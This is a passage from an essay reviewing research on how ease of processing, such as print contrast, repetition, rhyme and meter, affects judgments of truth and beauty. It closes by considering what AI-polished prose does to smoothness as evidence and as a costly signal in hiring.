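The Moses experiment appeared to show a much larger effect of print, but its groups were small. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, report that 15 of 17 students missed the error in the easy typeface, compared with 8 of 15 in the difficult one (53%, which Schwarz's later chapter gives as 52%). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 39, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

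Song and Schwarz found a similar pattern when they asked 60 other students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (the man in the story is Jonah). With the easy typeface, 47% missed the error, compared with 23% with the difficult one. But in the first experiment, fewer students answered an ordinary question correctly when the print was difficult. Asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% of those reading easy print named Switzerland, compared with 53% of those reading difficult print. The second experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could easily be due to chance. Difficult print may therefore make people doubt their first answer, whether it is right or wrong.

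Attempts to replicate the Moses result have had mixed success. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a failed attempt by Meyer and Frederick. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes an online repeat with 52 people, in which 92% missed the error in the easy typeface, compared with 69% in the difficult one. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.04), and would not have been if one more person in the difficult-typeface group had missed the error.

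Larger studies of other trick questions give little reason to expect an effect. Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 experiments involving more than 7,000 people and found that hard-to-read print did not help people solve math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) found the same for verbal puzzles.

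These results weaken the idea that smooth text persuades because readers check a claim more carefully when it is hard to read. They are still consistent with the simpler idea that ease makes a claim feel right, which the studies of repetition and contrast support independently.

### Ease is relative

People notice ease mainly when it changes. In Unkelbach and Greifeneder's example, the faces of one's family at breakfast are very easy to recognise but produce no particular feeling, while a friend's face in a crowd of strangers does produce one.

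In 2009, Dechêne and colleagues tested whether this also applies to truth. Some participants judged a list that mixed repeated and new statements, and others judged lists that were all repeated or all new. Repeated statements seemed truer only in the mixed lists. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke had found a similar effect in 2008 by varying the contrast of the print. Easy-to-read statements seemed truer than hard-to-read ones only when their contrast differed from that of the preceding statements.

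There is little evidence on whether repetition makes statements seem truer to people who see only repeated ones. In almost all studies of repetition, each person judges both repeated and new statements. Only five of the results that Ye and colleagues collected come from studies where one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. The average effect in those five was 0.17, with an uncertainty range from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect or with one larger than the usual estimate.

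If readers judge ease by comparison, no claim in a uniformly smooth text has an advantage over the claims around it. The text as a whole may still have an advantage, because readers also compare it with what they expected and with other things they have read. A clear explanation of tax law may feel surprisingly easy, and a polished answer may seem more convincing beside a clumsy one. This advantage could shrink as people get used to polished text. For the same reason, experiments that show people both a smooth and a rough version may overestimate the effect on someone who only ever sees the smooth one.

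### Learning that easy means false

Unkelbach and Greifeneder propose that people learn from experience to take ease as a sign of truth rather than falsehood, because statements that are easy to process turn out to be true more often than not. If so, people who find that easy statements are usually false should learn to take ease as a sign of falsehood.

In Unkelbach's 2007 experiments, participants judged whether statements were true and found out after each one whether they had been right. For one group, the true statements always appeared in faint print and the false ones in strong print. When this group later judged other statements without feedback, they tended to call the easy-to-read ones false.

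Unkelbach ran another experiment to test whether people had simply learned a rule about colours. Participants trained with faint and strong print, then judged repeated and new statements, all printed in black on white. Those who had learned to associate faint print with truth were now more likely to call the new statements true and the repeated ones false. A rule about colours could not explain this, so they had apparently learned something about ease itself.

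*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes later experiments by Silva and colleagues that complicate this conclusion. They gave people the same training with print but varied both contrast and repetition in the final test. People treated high-contrast print as a sign of falsehood, as they had learned to do, but still took repetition as a sign of truth. In another experiment, Silva and colleagues tried to train people directly to associate repetition with falsehood, but people went back to judging repeated statements as truer as soon as the feedback stopped. People can apparently distinguish some kinds of ease, and the link between repetition and truth is harder to undo than the link between clear print and truth.

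Telling people what ease means can also change what they conclude from it. In a 2001 study by Winkielman and Schwarz, participants recalled either four or twelve events from their childhood. The researchers told some of them that happy memories fade quickly, and others that unhappy memories do. In the first group, those who struggled to recall twelve events judged their childhood happier than those who easily recalled four. In the second group, the pattern reversed.

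Readers might likewise learn to distrust polished prose, either from experience or from a warning. To learn from experience, they would have to find out fairly often which polished claims were false. Participants in these experiments got that feedback within seconds, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer may never get it.

### Different kinds of ease

Vogel and colleagues proposed that people give more weight to ease that seems relevant to the judgment they are making. Conceptual fluency should therefore matter more when people judge whether a sentence is true, because truth depends on what the sentence means. Perceptual fluency should matter more for judgments of beauty, which depends partly on how the sentence looks.

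In the first experiment, 264 people read trivia statements and then judged a second set. Half of the second set paraphrased statements from the first, and half was new. Half of the statements in the second set appeared in strong contrast and half in weak contrast. One group rated how true each statement was and another rated how pretty it was, both on 6-point scales. The table shows how much each kind of ease raised the average ratings in this experiment and in a second one with 102 people.

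| Judgment | Repeated content | Strong contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, experiment 1 | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Truth, experiment 2 | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Beauty, experiment 1 | No reliable difference | +1.00 |
| Beauty, experiment 2 | +0.16 | +1.28 |

Repetition raised truth ratings three to four times as much as contrast did. The difference in contrast was clearly strong enough for people to notice, since it had a very large effect on judgments of beauty, so the gap is unlikely to mean only that the researchers chose too weak a contrast.

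In the first experiment, people who knew they would be rating beauty may have stopped reading the statements. The second experiment prevented this by telling people which rating to give only after each statement had disappeared from the screen. The overall pattern remained.

Dividing the differences in truth ratings by the spread of people's average ratings gives a rough *d* for contrast of 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. For repetition, *d* is about 0.5 and 1.1. The first experiment's results are therefore close to the earlier estimates for both kinds of ease, and they come from a single group of people judging the same statements.

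Vogel and colleagues point out that participants could always use both kinds of ease in their judgments, and that people may rely more on how easy the print is to read when they have no better cue. If sound works like print, rhyme should do more to make a sentence pleasant than to make it believable.

### Other explanations of the repetition effect

People might believe repeated statements simply because they remember them. In a 1979 study by Bacon, people rated statements as truer when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had.

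Conscious memory can't fully explain why people believe repeated statements more. Begg, Anas and Farinacci found in 1992 that people believed statements they had seen before more than new ones, even when they couldn't remember seeing them. A vague sense of familiarity could still play a part, but it is hard to separate from ease of reading, because people often take ease as a sign that they have come across something before.

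A stronger challenge is the idea that people judge a statement by how well it matches the connections in their memory. On this view, reading a statement strengthens the links between the things it mentions, so the same statement seems truer later. Unkelbach and Rom tested this in 2017 with pairs of contradictory statements. People who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" later responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi", presumably because most of the words were familiar, but they were less likely to believe it. If ease alone made statements seem true, they should have believed it more.

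Vogel and colleagues reply that response times combine two kinds of ease. The second sentence may be easier to read but harder to fit with what the person has just learned, and this second difficulty is what should matter when people judge whether it is true. Their reply can explain the result, but if fitting a claim into memory counts as a form of ease, the two theories become very difficult to tell apart.

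Repetition may make a statement seem true through more than one process. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* describes experiments that used a mathematical model to split the time people take to decide into parts. The results suggest that repetition makes a statement quicker to read, gives people an initial leaning towards "true", and helps them gather support for that answer faster. The last effect is less certain, because in the second experiment it appeared only when the analysis included the time people spent reading the question.

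Links in memory cannot easily explain why dark print makes a statement seem truer, because the print adds no new link between Osorno and Chile. The better explanation is still that readers mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth. But the largest and best-supported effect in this research may depend heavily on what people have stored in memory, so it is a poor guide to how much style alone can do.

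### How far knowledge protects people

In 2015, Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh found that repetition raised belief even in statements about things people already knew, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. They explained this with a model in which ease dominates, which *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines. The effect also extends to subjects on which people hold firm views. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people who accept climate science.

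Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) argue in *The illusory certainty* that people who know something about a subject process claims about it more fluently, because the claims activate related ideas that fit together. Someone who knows a little about a subject might therefore find a false claim about it easier to accept than someone who knows nothing about it would. They also note that people tend to feel more confident in their judgments of repeated statements.

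Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably increased belief in extremely implausible statements, although some studies have found an effect on less extreme ones. Repetition also affects some people more than others. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgments from 543 people over 33 days and found that these differences were substantial and behaved like a lasting trait. Cognitive ability does not seem to explain much of the variation, since Ye and colleagues report that it makes little difference to the effect.

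The effect depends more on what people do when they first read a statement. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, it was 0.47 when people only read the statements at first, but 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true, which is too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Judging a statement may prompt people to use knowledge they otherwise wouldn't. But studies that tested people again later suggest that this protection wears off after about two days.

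## What rhyme and rhythm do to the reader and listener

Rhyme can make the sound of a sentence easy to follow but its meaning harder to understand, because a writer often has to use an odd word, drop an article or change the word order to get the rhyme. This complicates the simplest misattribution explanation, which is that rhyming sentences are easy to process and people mistake this ease for truth.

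### German proverbs in four versions

Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015), in *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, looked for both effects in the same sentences. They chose 32 old German proverbs that most people no longer know. Each had a rhyme, a regular meter and brevity, which here means leaving out words that an ordinary sentence would include. The researchers then wrote three more versions of each proverb with some or all of these features removed. They later dropped two proverbs because of mistakes in the versions, which left 30. They illustrate the method with an English saying:

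| Features kept | Example |
|---|---|
| Rhyme, brevity and meter | East or West, home is best |
| Brevity and meter | North or South, home is best |
| Rhyme | Whether it's in the East or West, being at home is best |
| None | Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best |

Putting the missing words back usually broke the meter too, so brevity and meter count as one feature, and the study can't show which matters more.

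Three separate groups rated all the versions on 7-point scales. Twenty people rated how easy the sentences were to understand. They found the plain versions easiest and the other three harder by about the same amount. Another 27 people rated the originals most succinct, followed by the versions with only rhyme, those with only brevity and meter, and the plain ones. A third group of 20 rated beauty. Rhyme made the sentences more beautiful, but brevity and meter made no reliable difference.

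The originals were thus more beautiful than the plain versions and harder to understand. This is a problem for the idea that rhyme persuades through ease, because Vogel and colleagues' experiments suggest that judgments of truth depend more on how easily people grasp a sentence's meaning than on how easily they take in its surface. Menninghaus and colleagues answer that rhyme and meter make a sentence's sound easier to process but its meaning harder. However, they inferred that the sound was easier to process from the ratings of beauty and succinctness and from earlier research, and did not measure it.

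McGlone and Tofighbakhsh had found rhyming and non-rhyming sayings equally easy to understand. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because McGlone and Tofighbakhsh replaced only one rhyming word in each saying. The closest German equivalent is therefore the comparison between the full original and the short, metrical version without rhyme, and those two versions didn't differ reliably in difficulty either.

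The plain German versions changed much more. "Klein und wacker baut den Acker", roughly "Small and hardy tills the field", became a statement that diligent, unpretentious work brings the best results. The plain version explains the metaphor as well as removing the rhyme, so it would be easier to understand regardless of any effect of rhyme. The researchers also added words such as "often" to many of the longer versions, which weakens the claim.

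### Choosing a proverb to persuade someone

In a second study, Menninghaus and colleagues showed 20 people all four versions of each proverb together and asked which one they would use, in a suitable context, to get someone to act on its message. The odds ratios below show how many times people chose a version for each time they chose the plain one. The last column gives each version's implied share of all choices.

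| Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, brevity and meter | 1.90 (1.23 to 2.96) | 50% |
| Plain | 1 | 26% |
| Rhyme only | 0.63 (0.41 to 0.99) | 17% |
| Brevity and meter only | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.42) | 7% |

Rhyme alone made people less likely to choose a sentence, and so did brevity with meter. If the two effects had simply combined, the odds ratio for the full original would have been about 0.18 (0.63 × 0.28), but it was more than ten times that. Menninghaus and colleagues conclude that the features help only when enough of them occur together. Another possibility is that the partly altered versions sounded like botched proverbs. "North or South, home is best" seems to set up a rhyme that never comes, and people could see the successful version beside it.

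In either case, taking the rhyme out of a terse, metrical saying produces the kind of sentence that people in this study chose least. They preferred the full original to that version by nearly seven to one, but to the plain sentence by less than two to one. If accuracy ratings follow the same pattern, the 1999 experiment on rhyming sayings may overstate how much a writer gains by using a rhyme instead of ordinary prose.

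These are choices by speakers, who may be wrong about what persuades listeners. Menninghaus and colleagues had first run a pilot study in which people rated how persuasive they found the proverbs, but the results were inconclusive. The researchers suggest that a proverb may need a suitable context to persuade anyone, which a long list of unconnected proverbs doesn't provide. That is plausible, but the study still provides no evidence that the rhyming versions changed anyone's mind.

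The researchers offer three explanations for why people preferred sentences that were harder to understand. The pleasing sound may outweigh the difficulty. The difficulty may itself be attractive, because working out a meaning leads to a deeper understanding. Or people may pay attention to the sound and overlook the difficulty, as they do when they enjoy a pop song in a language they barely know. If readers work harder on the meaning, they should be more likely to notice a false claim, but if they are absorbed in the sound, they should be less likely to. Testing this would require rhyming claims that are clearly true or false, which proverbs seldom are.

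### Why a rhyme can be hard to understand

The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in 1960 that ambiguity is inseparable from language built on repeated patterns, such as verse. Wallot and Menninghaus (2018), in *Ambiguity effects of rhyme and meter*, tested this with rhymed, metrical proverbs and versions without either feature. Ambiguity explained a substantial part of the extra difficulty of the rhymed, metrical versions, and people took longer to read the words of sentences they rated as ambiguous or hard. However, many of the rhymed, metrical sentences were not very ambiguous, so Jakobson was wrong to call the two inseparable. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rhyme and Meter render sentences (often) more ambiguous* (2018) attributes the ambiguity to the limits that rhyme and meter put on a writer's choice and order of words.

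Ambiguity probably doesn't explain much of the 1999 result. It could help a saying seem true, because readers can settle on whichever meaning they agree with, but the plain versions were about as ambiguous as the rhyming ones.

In *Parallelisms and deviations*, Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the helpful and harmful parts of verse. They gave 282 people 96 German texts (poems, humorous couplets and proverbs), each in one of four versions with or without rhyme and meter. For each version, they counted repeated patterns of any kind per syllable, including rhyme, meter and alliteration. They also counted departures from normal language per syllable, such as shortened words and unusual word order.

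An average syllable in the original proverbs belonged to 5.3 patterns, compared with 1.0 in the plain versions. The originals also departed from normal language about ten times as often (0.34 departures per syllable, compared with 0.03). The table shows how much the ratings changed, on a 7-point scale, when a text had one standard deviation more patterns or departures.

| Rating | More repeated patterns | More departures from normal language |
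|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Beauty and liking | +0.52 | −0.38 |

Repeated patterns may help readers because they make the next words more predictable. On this account, when a rhymed sentence is hard to understand, the difficulty comes from the unusual words or word order the writer used to make it rhyme. A rhyme that uses ordinary words in their ordinary order should add little difficulty.

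The evidence for this is mostly statistical, because the texts with the most patterns also tended to have the most odd language. When the analysis controlled for whether each version had rhyme and meter, odd language no longer had a significant effect. A cleaner test would vary the odd wording while keeping the rhyme and meter the same.

The benefits of adding patterns also shrank as a text became more patterned. The gains in ease of understanding eventually levelled off, so a writer who already uses a lot of rhyme and repetition has little clarity to gain by adding more.

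### What brain responses show

Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp give some indication of how easily people process a line while they are hearing it, which ratings can't show. In *Aesthetic appreciation of poetry correlates with ease of processing in event-related potentials*, Obermeier, Kotz and colleagues (2016) played 18 people 60 four-line German stanzas, each in four versions. They measured the response to the final word of each stanza, including the N400, a dip in voltage roughly 400 milliseconds after a word begins. The dip is usually smaller when a word is easier to process.

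Rhyme made the N400 smaller only in stanzas with a regular meter. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2016) takes this as a sign that rhyme mainly serves to highlight the meter, marking where each line ends. But the listeners' ratings followed a different pattern:

| Average liking, 1 to 5 | With rhyme | Without rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| With meter | 3.52 | 2.70 |
| Without meter | 3.24 | 2.59 |

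People liked rhyming stanzas more even without meter, although the N400 showed no reliable sign that those rhymes were easier to process. This suggests that at least some of the pleasure of rhyme comes from something other than easier processing.

Obermeier and colleagues also checked whether the people whose brain responses changed most were those whose liking changed most. For meter, they were, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 for the N400, depending on the part of the scalp, and some stronger correlations for a later response. For rhyme, all the correlations were close to zero.

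These correlations are very imprecise because the study had only 18 listeners. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.48, and from about −0.39 to 0.54 for a correlation of 0.10, the largest between rhyme and the N400. So the study can't establish that meter and rhyme work differently. But it offers less support than its title might suggest for the idea that people like rhyme because it is easy to process.

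Some effects of verse don't depend on understanding the words. For one experiment in *Aesthetic and emotional effects of meter and rhyme in poetry* (2013), Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues turned real stanzas into nonsense by changing the consonants and keeping the vowels. "Holdes Bitten, mild Verlangen" ("Sweet pleading, gentle longing") became "horbef dickel, lirg selmanem". The 17 listeners still preferred rhyme and meter, but they were asked to consider sound and rhythm when rating how much they liked each stanza, so they may have noticed these features more than an ordinary listener would.

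People can also respond to verse without being able to identify what they are responding to. Vaughan-Evans, Trefor and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit Detection of Poetic Harmony by the Naïve Brain*, had Welsh speakers read sentences that followed or broke the strict rules of a traditional form of Welsh poetry. The readers had no special knowledge of the form, and their answers did not distinguish correct sentences from incorrect ones, but their brains responded distinctively to the last word of the correct sentences. This makes it easier to understand how McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's students could favour rhyming sayings while denying that rhyme had anything to do with accuracy. However, the Welsh study shows only that readers detected the form, not that it made them more likely to believe a claim.

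### Reading speed and enjoyment

If rhyme makes sentences seem truer by making them easier to read, the rhymes that speed up reading most should also affect judgments most. Blohm and colleagues tested something close to this by recording eye movements in their experiment with Dutch couplets. Rhyme did not speed up reading in general, but the more it shortened the time people spent on the rhyme words, the more it tended to raise their ratings of how meaningful the couplet was. Differences in reading time explained about 11% of the variation in rhyme's effect on these ratings.

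This is some of the most direct evidence that ease of processing plays a part in how rhyme affects people's judgment of content. Other causes and chance account for the remaining 89% of the variation. The result is a correlation, so some other property of a good rhyme could make it both quick to read and meaningful.

Reading time is also an uncertain measure of ease. Menninghaus and Wallot (2021), in *What the eyes reveal about (reading) poetry*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they read ten German poems with and without rhyme and meter. Rhyme and meter made no difference to overall measures such as total reading time, but people read the second word of a rhyming pair faster than the first, as expected if the first word prepares them for the second. They also looked longer at the last word of each line when the poem had rhyme, meter or both.

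Readers may look at a word for longer because it is difficult or because they are enjoying it, which Menninghaus and Wallot call savoring. There is some evidence of savoring in the poems that people liked best. Readers spent longer on individual words in those poems but finished them sooner, because they went back to reread less often. It is therefore risky to treat reading speed as a simple measure of how easy a text feels.

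### Rhyme and memory

Rhyme could also affect belief by making a claim easier to remember. Someone who recalls "Woes unite..." and knows that the saying rhymes can rule out "enemies", "rivals" and almost every word except "foes". If this helps people remember the saying, they can repeat it, and repetition makes statements seem truer. Rhyme could affect belief this way even if it did not make the claim more convincing the first time someone heard it.

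A rhyme also brings earlier words back to mind. In experiments by Lea, Elfenbein and Rapp, which the Psychonomic Society summarises, people read poems in rhyming couplets and said whether a particular word had appeared earlier. Students recognised the word faster just after reading a rhyme for the line that contained it, but not just before, so they didn't seem to be anticipating the rhyme. A group of 33 poets, rap artists, English professors and advanced graduate students did seem to anticipate it. Rhyme limits which words can come next, but ordinary readers may make little use of this until they reach the rhyming word. Expectations may matter more in poetry with a familiar scheme. *The Effects of Emotional Design on Multimedia Learning* describes Chinese studies in which expecting a rhyme affected how readers processed the sound of a character and then its meaning.

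The effect on recall can be modest. Hu and colleagues had Chinese students study 40 pairs of words, half of which rhymed, as "force" and "horse" do in English. While studying, the students estimated how likely they were to remember each pair. Later they saw the first word of each pair and had to recall the second. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher recall and the students' estimates were for rhyming pairs.

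| Experiment | How students studied | Gain in recall | Gain in expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64 students) | Silently | 0.6 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| 2 (64 students) | Aloud | 4 | 5.6 |
| 4 (81 students) | Aloud | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Rhyme reliably helped only the students who read the words aloud, though the difference between the first two experiments was small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, people who read a rhyming claim silently on a screen may get little of the benefit.

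Before the fourth experiment, the students predicted that they would remember 15 percentage points more of the rhyming pairs than of the non-rhyming ones. After studying the pairs, they lowered their prediction to 3.5 points, close to the actual gain. In the third experiment, a questionnaire, 60 of 64 students thought that rhyming pairs would be easier to remember. People evidently believe consciously that rhyme helps memory, but not that it makes a saying more accurate.

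Rhyme also made it harder for students to tell which pairs they had learned. Hu and colleagues measured how well each student's estimates matched what they later remembered, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the fourth experiment, the average was 0.15 for rhyming pairs and 0.28 for the others. Students probably raised their estimates for all the rhyming pairs and paid less attention to how well they knew each one. If readers treat claims the same way, rhyme would make them more willing to accept statements in general and worse at telling true ones from false ones. However, the experiment tested only word pairs.

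The German choice study adds some support to the case for memory. It shows which wording people would choose to pass on, and half the time they chose the original with all its features, though it provides little evidence about what listeners believe. A proverb that people prefer to use and recall more easily should reach more listeners, more often. Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from separate experiments with different materials. A convincing test would follow the same claims, in rhyming and plain form, over several weeks and record who repeated them and who came to believe them.

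### Voice, accent and song

Obermeier and colleagues used recordings by a professional actor in both experiments. An actor might read rhyming verse with more feeling, so the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness and checked that the versions were similar in pitch and length. The preference for rhyme therefore probably came from the words rather than a livelier performance.

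The small sample probably doesn't explain why Jambrovic found no preference for rhyme, because Obermeier and colleagues found clear preferences with even fewer listeners. The synthetic voice may have weakened the rhythm or made all the stanzas equally unpleasant. But the experiments also differed in language, stanzas and instructions, so testing whether the voice matters would require playing the same stanzas in both a human and a synthetic voice.

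There is less evidence on whether a speaker's voice affects belief. Misattribution can explain why American listeners found trivia less credible in a foreign accent, because an unfamiliar accent takes more effort to follow. It also predicts that people are more likely to believe a speaker they can hear clearly, on a good recording and at a comfortable pace.

But a voice, unlike print colour, also gives listeners information about the speaker. An accent can trigger prejudice, fast speech can suggest either confidence or nerves, and a poor recording can suggest an amateur. Any of these could affect credibility even if every word were equally easy to understand. A study could separate these effects from those of ease of understanding by keeping the same speaker and adding background noise that listeners know is unrelated to the speaker.

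Songs are even harder to study because they combine so many features. The stanzas in Obermeier and colleagues' experiments have the same form as many German pop songs, but a song adds a melody and usually repeats its chorus. If people came to believe a claim they heard in a song, the cause could be the rhyme, the meter, the melody, the repetition or their affection for the singer.

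## Whether beauty and clarity are evidence of truth

People can reasonably judge a statement partly by its beauty or ease of processing, because even a crude cue can be right more often than not. The cue's reliability depends on where the beauty or ease comes from and on how often false statements also have it.

### Beauty as ease of processing

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that people find things beautiful largely because those things are easy to process. They define beauty as a pleasure that people feel without any reasoning and that seems to belong to the object. Philosophers have long disputed whether beauty lies in the object or in the person perceiving it, and on this theory it depends on both. Nearly everyone finds a symmetrical pattern easy to take in, while a musical interval may be easy only for people who grew up hearing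 it.

The theory rests on four assumptions:

1. Some objects are easier to process than others. Symmetry, strong contrast and earlier exposure all help.
2. Easy processing feels pleasant in itself.
3. People use this pleasure to judge beauty, unless they have a reason to disregard it.
4. As in judgments of truth, ease counts for more when it comes as a surprise and its source is unclear.

In an experiment on the first two assumptions, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects. Before each picture, they flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. Winkielman and Cacioppo measured facial muscle activity and found that easily processed pictures activated the smiling muscle within three seconds, before participants rated them.

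Another experiment suggests that liking depends on the pleasure that ease brings, and not directly on the ease itself. Winkielman and Fazendeiro played music while people rated pictures, some of which followed a related word. People who believed the music affected how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words, but those who believed it affected their feelings did not.

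In *On Judgments of Truth & Beauty*, Schwarz (2006) uses the theory to explain why beauty and truth seem related. A sentence that is easy to process seems both more beautiful and more true, so readers tend to find the same sentences beautiful and true, even if beautiful statements are no more often true than ugly ones. This would explain the appeal of the Keats heuristic without justifying it. The link between the two judgments is probably loose, since Vogel and colleagues found that clear print increased perceived beauty much more than perceived truth.

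### Why people also enjoy difficult things

People don't judge beauty by ease alone. They generally don't prefer a single note to a chord, though the note is easier to process, and the old German proverbs that readers found most beautiful were also harder to understand than the plain versions.

Reber and colleagues reply that a complex piece of music may please because listeners expect it to be hard to follow and find it easy. This could also explain why liking often rises with complexity and then falls. In a very simple pattern the source of the ease is obvious, so people don't mistake it for beauty, while a very complex pattern is no longer easy. They also suggest that complexity can help people grasp what something means, which may outweigh the extra work of taking it in, and that experts may like complex art because training has made it easier for them.

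Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, separate pleasure from interest, so that people can like something difficult because it interests them. The distinction could matter for belief, because a reader who stays with a difficult passage out of interest has more time to notice a flaw than one who reads quickly through an easy passage with pleasure.

So many replies are available that the theory can explain almost any preference after the fact. It makes a firm prediction only when researchers measure ease separately from liking, as they did by timing how fast people recognised the pictures.

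### When ease is a fair guide

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) asked whether the link Schwarz draws between ease of processing and familiar, coherent claims justifies using ease as a cue to truth. They concluded that it does if people encounter more true statements than false ones, and that the cue works better as the share of true statements rises.

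Familiarity is better evidence of truth when a larger share of what a listener hears is true. Suppose ten people tell a listener where Osorno is. Nine correctly say Chile and one says Peru. The true answer will feel more familiar because the listener has heard it more often. If seven of the ten had made the same mistake, the false answer would feel more familiar.

This defence doesn't cover every kind of ease. True claims are no more likely than false ones to be printed in darker ink, and they are no easier to rhyme. But smooth prose may be some evidence of truth, though weak, because people who understand a subject can often explain it more clearly, and a writer who takes care over sentences may also take care over facts.

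### Beauty in science

Scientists have made stronger claims for beauty. The physicist Richard Feynman believed that "you can recognize truth by its beauty and simplicity". Schwarz replies that the history of science is full of beautiful theories that proved wrong. In 1596, for example, Johannes Kepler proposed that the spacing of the six known planets matched that of the five regular solids, such as the cube, nested one inside another.

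Individual examples can't settle whether beauty is evidence of truth. It is evidence only if true theories are beautiful more often than false ones, and a fair count would be difficult. People remember successful theories better than failed ones. Success may also make a theory beautiful, because physicists spend years studying the theories that worked, and on Reber and colleagues' account this practice makes those theories easier to process and more pleasing. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to record how beautiful scientists found each theory before anyone tested it.

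A physicist's sense of beauty could still be some evidence that a theory is true. If that sense comes from long practice with successful theories, the physicist may find a new theory beautiful because it resembles them. Beauty would then be a better guide when the right theory is similar to earlier ones than when the problem requires a new kind of theory.

Simplicity, the other half of Feynman's remark, gives scientists a reason to favour a theory whether or not they find it beautiful. A theory with many adjustable parts can fit almost any set of observations, so a good fit is stronger evidence for a theory with few adjustable parts, which could easily have failed.

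### How much smooth writing should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much confidence smooth writing should add:

new odds = old odds × (share of true claims that are smooth ÷ share of false claims that are smooth)

In a hypothetical set of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 60 of the true claims are written smoothly, but only 40 of the false ones are. A reader starts with even odds that any given claim is true. If the claim is smooth, the reader should multiply those odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which gives a probability of 60%. Counting confirms this, since 60 of the 100 smooth claims are true.

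Now suppose writers start using AI, and 90% of both true and false claims are smooth as a result. The ratio is 90/90, or 1, so smoothness should not change the reader's belief. The table adds a third case, in which only people making false claims use AI.

| Case | True claims that are smooth | False claims that are smooth | Chance a smooth claim is true | Chance a rough claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
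| Before AI | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| AI polishes both | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| AI polishes only false claims | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

In the second case, a reader who keeps the old habit will give each smooth claim a 60% chance of being true, which is 10 points too high. The reader will also rate rough claims 10 points too low, but these are now rare. The reader's average confidence across all 200 claims rises from 50% to 58%, although no more of them are true than before.

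Treating smooth text as suspicious would be just as wrong in the second case. It would make sense only in the third, where smoothness has become a sign of falsehood. People can learn to reverse the cue this way, as Unkelbach's experiments with faint print showed, but they need to know which case they are in.

Most smoothly worded claims can be true without smooth wording being evidence of truth. If 80% of all claims were true and AI polished 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, then 80% of the smooth claims would be true, and so would 80% of the rough ones.

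### Good prose as a costly signal

Smooth writing could carry information partly because it took effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a difficult action can signal a quality that others can't observe directly. The signal works if the action is easier for people who have the quality, so that only they find it worthwhile. For example, a good programmer who understands a job advertisement can write a specific reply quickly, while a weak one would need much longer and might not bother.

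Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happened to such signals on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short coding jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, employers valued a one standard deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 reduction in the bid, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took more effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

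Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job. In April 2023 the platform had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before AI and removed the written signal. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates for an extreme case in which proposals reveal nothing about ability and the rest of the market stays the same, not observed changes in hiring.

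Employers can also turn to other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after an AI cover-letter tool became available on the same platform, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% and employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories. Such evidence may be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could see about workers, such as their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

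Neither study is about whether claims are true. Tailoring is also partly about content, since a tailored proposal deals with the particular job. But the studies show that a written cue lost its value when it became easy to produce, and that people relied on it less as a result. Cui and colleagues found that the change began immediately and was larger among experienced employers.

Readers of ordinary prose may adjust more slowly than employers, because they seldom get the same feedback. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the signalling argument to prose in general. Its 81 readers showed no detectable ability to tell fluent fabrications from true text without other cues.

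### Borrowed moments of insight

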